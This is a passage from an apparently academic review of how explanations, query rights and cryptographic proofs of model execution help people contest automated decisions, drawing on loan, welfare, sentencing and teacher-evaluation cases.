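| Sufficient reason | Wrong entries among those that forced the decision | A badly built model | Low for sums and short rules, high for large neural networks |
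| Contrastive reason | An entry whose correction would reverse the decision | A badly built model | Similar to a sufficient reason |
| Certified recourse | Rules that no feasible change could satisfy | Wrong entries about things the person cannot change | Agreeing on what people can change |
| Commitment and zero-knowledge proof | Use of the wrong model, or wrong arithmetic | Wrong data, or a badly built model | Engineering and the vendor's cooperation |
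| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Reliance on sex or race across many decisions | A mistake in one person's case | Replacing the decision system |

Due process most strongly supports contrastive reasons, because they show people which entries to check and, for a tool like Idaho's, can be computed by subtraction alone. It gives the least support to certified recourse, because a disabled person whose budget is wrong should not have to change anything to receive the care she is owed.

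Computing time is unlikely to decide the matter. Yadav and colleagues needed a minute or two to prove a LIME explanation of a small model, while an Idaho appeal hearing usually took two to four hours, not counting preparation. Building the system and persuading the vendor to take part would cost more, but an agency could spread that cost over thousands of people.

The value of the safeguard is harder to establish. Idaho's programme had about 3,600 participants, so the state's estimate implies that the tool gave between 360 and 540 of them too little. The software may have added up all those budgets correctly. If so, a proof of the arithmetic would not have helped these participants, who needed better data, regular testing and a person with the power to increase their budgets.

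In Michigan, a sufficient reason might have exposed the fault. A notice giving that reason would have read: "We found that you committed fraud because your records do not match and you did not answer our questionnaire. We make this finding about everyone in that position." Any claimant, lawyer or judge who read it could have seen what was wrong with the rule. However, nobody would have seen the notice if it had been sent to the same abandoned account.

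A guarantee would probably not have changed the result for Loomis. A sufficient reason could have identified which of the 21 answers forced a high score, but he could already check all of them, and the justices accepted that the sentence did not depend on the score. Loomis also argued that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state replied that it only compared men with other men, and neither side could show who was right because of the trade secret. Northpointe could have settled this dispute by proving how the score changed when the recorded sex changed. But the justices thought that either use of sex would make the scores more accurate, so the answer would not have won him a new sentence.

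Cryptography could have mattered most in the Houston case, where it would have helped the district answer much of the only claim that survived. The judge defined an accurate score as one calculated according to SAS's own method, from the right data, by properly tested software. SAS could have made a cryptographic commitment to its software and proved that this software produced each teacher's score, without revealing the code or any student's results. If the state's testing agency had also committed to the test scores, the same proof could have shown that SAS used them unaltered.

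Some of the claim would have remained. A proof shows that the committed software ran, including any bugs in it, but does not show that the district linked the right students to each teacher. The district would also still have refused to correct individual scores because of the expense. However, it could have argued that teachers no longer needed the code to check the calculation, and the judge had already ruled that the Constitution permits a blunt measure.

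The settlement raises the same issue because it bars dismissals only while teachers cannot "independently test or challenge" their scores. A district with valid proofs might claim that this condition no longer holds. The teachers could reasonably reply that confirming a calculation is different from testing it. To test her score, a teacher would need to find out what it would have been with a corrected class list, which would require the district to let her rerun the model.

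## Whether a correct explanation is enough to contest a decision

Suppose the bank in the loan example proves that it refuses everyone with a short credit history and heavy card use. The first applicant's record is accurate, and the bank applied the same rule to her as to everyone else. She now knows why it refused her, but the explanation gives her no reason to think it should have decided differently. Two papers from 2026 conclude that explanations support challenges less than researchers had assumed.

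### What it means to contest a decision

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke a decision. Revoking includes reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the procedure again. They distinguish contestability from justification, which is about whether an organisation should use the model at all. Experts have to establish justification from the model's performance across the whole population. They also distinguish contestability from recourse, which assumes that the decision was right. A person who contests a decision suspects an error, and the organisation may have an interest in hiding it.

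While Huang and Grote ask only for enough information to trigger a review, Freiesleben and colleagues look for information that should make the organisation reverse its decision by its own standards. They rank the possible findings from strongest to weakest:

- The decision is normatively contestable if the bank refused someone who would have repaid.
- It is epistemically contestable if the bank refused someone whose true features make repayment likely enough to meet its own threshold.
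- It is "somewhere contestable" if the model decides wrongly about some record similar to the applicant's.
- The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimated probability is off for some similar record, even if no decision changes.

Most models make errors somewhere, so the two weaker findings give the bank little reason to reverse a particular refusal.

### When an explanation conflicts with common sense

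An explanation that conflicts with the applicant's beliefs about sensible lending can be a sign of an error. Freiesleben and colleagues study three such conflicts and assume in each that the applicant's belief is correct.

An applicant may believe that very similar people should get the same decision, and learn from a counterfactual that the model would have accepted someone almost identical to her. One of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the acceptance. She may believe that a higher income should never count against anyone, and find that LIME gives income a negative coefficient. If LIME's weighted sum fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some similar record, though perhaps by too little to change any decision. Or she may believe that certain facts should be enough for acceptance, while Anchors reports that other facts about her nearly always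 lead to refusal. If enough people fit both descriptions, the model wrongly refuses some of them. In each case the paper proves that there is an error nearby, but gives a counterexample in which the applicant's own decision is correct.

Such beliefs are also often mistaken. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out the loan.

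The paper does not consider explanations with a logical proof. A proof would remove the sampling error in Anchors, but the applicant would still have to defend her belief. Suppose she thinks the bank should always grant loans of 10,000 euros or less because they are so safe. If the bank proves that {H, U} forces a refusal for any loan size, this confirms that its rule contradicts hers. To show that hers is better, she would need repayment records, which no proof about the model contains.

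### Which complaints an explanation can support

Explanations are most useful for complaints of discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer's model rejects. The model would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. They argue that the fact about race entitles him to demand a review, even if the extra year is the smaller change. But an employer that chooses which explanation to give could tell him only about the extra year.

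He would also need to know whether any combination of protected features changes the decision. A model might reject an applicant who differed from him only in race, or only in sex, but accept one who differed in both. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of protected features, which Huang and Grote consider a serious drawback of relying on counterfactuals. Logical methods reduce the number of separate checks needed. A solver can fix all the other features, leave race, sex, age and disability free, and search for any combination that changes the decision. A single query can prove that none exists, although the model may still use a proxy for a protected feature.

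A person may instead argue that a generally accurate model is wrong about him. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can learn from the explanation which pattern to dispute, but his argument depends on a diagnosis that the model was not given and on enough medical knowledge to see why it matters.

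### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One, described earlier, is a data error whose correction would change the decision. No explanation of the model contains the other two.

Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, and other choices would have produced a model with similar overall accuracy but different individual decisions. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 accept her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. In general, if her recorded features are right, the chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong about her is at least

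min(share of models that accept her, share of models that refuse her)

The paper recommends reporting this figure to each person. The figure is a good reason for someone to review the file, but a weaker ground for reversing the decision than the paper suggests. The minimum can never exceed 50%, and in this example most of the models support the refusal. A proved explanation would not reveal the disagreement, because it describes only the model the bank happened to choose.

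Overruling evidence is a fact that would change the decision but is not an input to the model. For example, if software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

The loan applicant might offer to have her parents guarantee the loan. A sufficient reason forces the refusal "whatever the other features are", but this includes only features in the model, so the bank cannot use its proof to dismiss her offer. She must still persuade a person that her parents' guarantee makes repayment likely enough, because the bank has no model that includes guarantees.

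### Whether the GDPR already provides this evidence

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all of this evidence. In their reading, the right to express a point of view lets a person submit overruling evidence, and the right to an explanation could include running the model on altered inputs and learning how far equally good models disagree. They also cite the regulation's preamble, which calls on organisations to correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors. They conclude that supplying only standard explanations is not enough to comply.

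Their argument is strongest for overruling evidence, which easily fits the wording of Article 22. The rest of it goes beyond *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which does not entitle people to the means of testing an explanation. A preamble can guide the interpretation of a regulation, but it does not create rights by itself. Huang and Grote are more cautious. They cite Article 22 as a reason to care about contestability but do not claim that legal procedures should follow their proposals.

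### A survey of 168 legal cases

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) asks whether people who obtained evidence about a system fared better than people who received only an explanation. The survey covers 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 on employment, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, public benefits, credit and insurance, and online platforms. The cases come from legal databases, regulators' enforcement records, academic surveys, journalism and advocacy groups' lists.

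Claimants had full access if they obtained the input data, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. They had partial access if they obtained only outputs or general patterns. Success means a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's formal finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

Of the 120 resolved cases, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had access and in 1 of the 11 where they did not. In that one case, public outcry and pressure from legislators led California to reverse mass lockouts from unemployment benefits. Stewart also rated the explanations people received.

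| Quality of explanation | Success with access to evidence | Success without access |
|---|---|---|
| High (specific factors) | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

Better explanations made almost no difference to people who had access, and all four people or groups with a detailed explanation but no access lost. Six claims against online platforms also failed despite full access. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

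Stewart does not claim that access caused the successes. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and claimants with strong cases are more likely to obtain disclosure. One researcher coded every case, and recoding 50 of them two weeks later changed three access ratings.

The coding has other problems. In borderline cases, the survey counted claimants who could make a specific, testable claim as having partial access and those with a general complaint as having none, so the rating partly measures the strength of the claim. It lists *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* as a success with full access, although the customer was still trying to obtain the information when the Court ruled. The full case list contains 14 resolved cases without access, not 11, and the paper's text describes three of the 14 as cases with access. Another three failed because of arbitration clauses. Some entries concern hidden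 fees or false advertising rather than a decision about an individual.

The survey is therefore weak evidence about how much access helps, but its account of how claimants used their evidence is more useful here. They verified that the system had processed their data correctly, compared their treatment with other people's, or tested how the system responded to different inputs. A zero-knowledge proof would let an applicant verify the processing, but not test the model on her own inputs.

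### A right to query the model

Stewart proposes a right to test the system, called counterfactual interrogation. A person could request this within 30 days of an adverse decision and then submit up to 50 altered versions of her record. She would receive a score, a confidence interval and a percentile ranking for each one, but no information about the model's internals. The organisation would have to use the version of the system that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in her favour.

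In the paper's example, an employer's system rejects Maria, aged 58, for an engineering job. She scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. Because this crosses the pass mark, she has grounds for appeal, and the employer must explain why the year matters for the job. A shift of more than 15 percentile points would also be grounds for appeal, though Stewart offers that threshold as a starting point for regulators to adjust.

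Huang and Grote similarly propose that the person choose the questions, so that the organisation cannot select only convenient counterfactuals. They accept a limit on the number of queries because unlimited access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data.

The limit matters more for some applicants than for others. The first loan applicant needs four queries to learn that changing either her credit history or her card use reverses the refusal. The second applicant, who fails both parts of the rule, is still refused after each of the four single changes. She can then try the six pairs, four of which work. If the bank has told her that {H, U} and {D, L} are her only sufficient reasons, she already knows that she must change one feature from each. A model with twenty features has 190 pairs, too many to test with 50 queries, so a guaranteed explanation would help people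 use a limited number of queries well.

Stewart acknowledges that a company could run a harmless model in test mode and a discriminatory one on real applicants, compares this to cheating in vehicle emissions tests, and proposes unannounced audits. A commitment would help here, because the company could instead attach a zero-knowledge proof to every answer, showing that the answer came from the same committed model as the original decision. This should be practical for small models, since each proof would cover a single model run.

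The proof would have to cover the whole input, so that no hidden entry could mark a record as a test. A committed model could still treat odd-looking records differently, as the models built to fool LIME and SHAP do. That is less of a problem when the altered record looks realistic. If Maria changes only her graduation year, she gets the answer that a real applicant with that record would get from the same model.

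### The record behind a decision

Someone challenging a decision also needs to know who made it and where to complain. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, lists ten questions that the record of a disputed decision should answer. Seven of them matter for a challenge:

- what someone claimed, and who claimed it
- what material the decision-maker considered
- who or what decided
- which rule applied, and how
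- what the outcome was, and where and for how long it holds
- what must stay true for the outcome to hold
- where a person can challenge it, and on what grounds.

Brandes compared the full list of ten questions with the form that online platforms in the European Union use to report why they restricted content. The form covers four of the questions fully and two partly. It has no place to state how the decision can be challenged. In a sample of 25 real statements from 25 platforms, only two addressed any of the four missing questions in free text. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, so the result is only a first indication.

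A letter with a proved sufficient reason would cover the rule and its application well, but the bank would have to add the rest. The record must also be true, and Brandes points out that checking the record alone cannot establish this. The reader has to inspect the items it cites or consult a second record that the decision-maker does not control, such as a public register of commitments. Together with a proof, such a register would show that the bank applied the rule it cited, but not that an employee read the applicant's letter.

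### Whether people can use a correct explanation

An applicant may fail to understand a completely faithful explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people who had at least a bachelor's degree. A simulated AI sorted wavy lines into two classes, depending on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap highlighted part of each line to explain the AI's decision. The researchers shifted the highlighting so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision for another 20.

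| Correctness of the explanation | Average share predicted correctly | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. Correctness clearly helped, although the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, some participants scored close to the guessing rate, and most could not describe the pattern. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. This supports the case for a guarantee, because people with poor explanations could not tell how little they had understood.

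The heatmap showed which areas affected the system's output but not what in those areas mattered, just as an attribution names a feature without stating the rule. A sufficient reason includes the values that led to the decision, so it may be easier to use. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) reports some evidence for this from tests with images. Participants who saw sufficient conditions predicted a model's behaviour with 8.1% higher precision than those who saw attributions, and counterfactuals gave an advantage of 14.2% on a separate task. The sufficient conditions came from a version of Anchors, so they were not logically proven to be sufficient.

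Counterfactuals did worse in a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025). Participants understood them significantly less well than feature-based explanations. Eight participants found the feature-based explanations helpful, but twelve found them hard to understand and missed the reasoning behind them. The loan study relied largely on participants' own views, while the image study measured its participants' predictions, so both results can be right.

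Lawyers have trouble with such explanations too. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts explanations of a bank's automated credit decisions from SHAP, DiCE and LORE (which produces if-then rules). Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. Although the scenario assumed that the explanations were true of the model, the experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' view of compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help people use their rights.

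None of these four studies tested an explanation backed by a proof or measured whether people could get a decision changed. But they suggest that a bank should test its letters on ordinary readers, even if it can prove its explanations correct.

### What a guarantee changes in the dispute

A defender of guaranteed explanations can accept most of this and reply that such explanations settle a necessary step in contesting a decision. Huang and Grote note that Kyle Behm, the job applicant rejected after personality tests, could hardly have begun his case unless a better test result would have got him an interview. A proof could have established at the start that it would. He would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder explained his results and did not affect his work, but a court should spend its time on those questions.

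The same applies to the loan. Once the bank has proved that {H, U} forced the refusal, it cannot later claim that the late payment was the real reason. The applicant can then question whether a short history and heavy card use justify refusing anyone, and ask for default rates among such borrowers. This helps her only if she has some way to challenge the rule. If the rule is lawful and the bank is satisfied with it, she may just learn sooner that she has no case.

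The other reply is that someone else can check and interpret the proof for her. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers who know the model, the field and earlier disputes could help people decide what to ask. Stewart proposes publicly funded testing services and cites fair housing testing in the United States, where trained testers submit paired applications that differ only in a characteristic such as race. Proofs suit this arrangement because an adviser can run the checking program without special access to the model. A regulator could also check a proof about the whole model once for every applicant.

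Advisers cost money, however, and they can help only if someone is obliged to consider the challenge. Stewart lists three reasons a challenge can fail even when the person has good evidence: she may have nowhere to appeal, the reviewers may have no standards to apply, or a successful appeal may change nothing, as in Houston, where the school district refused to correct individual scores.
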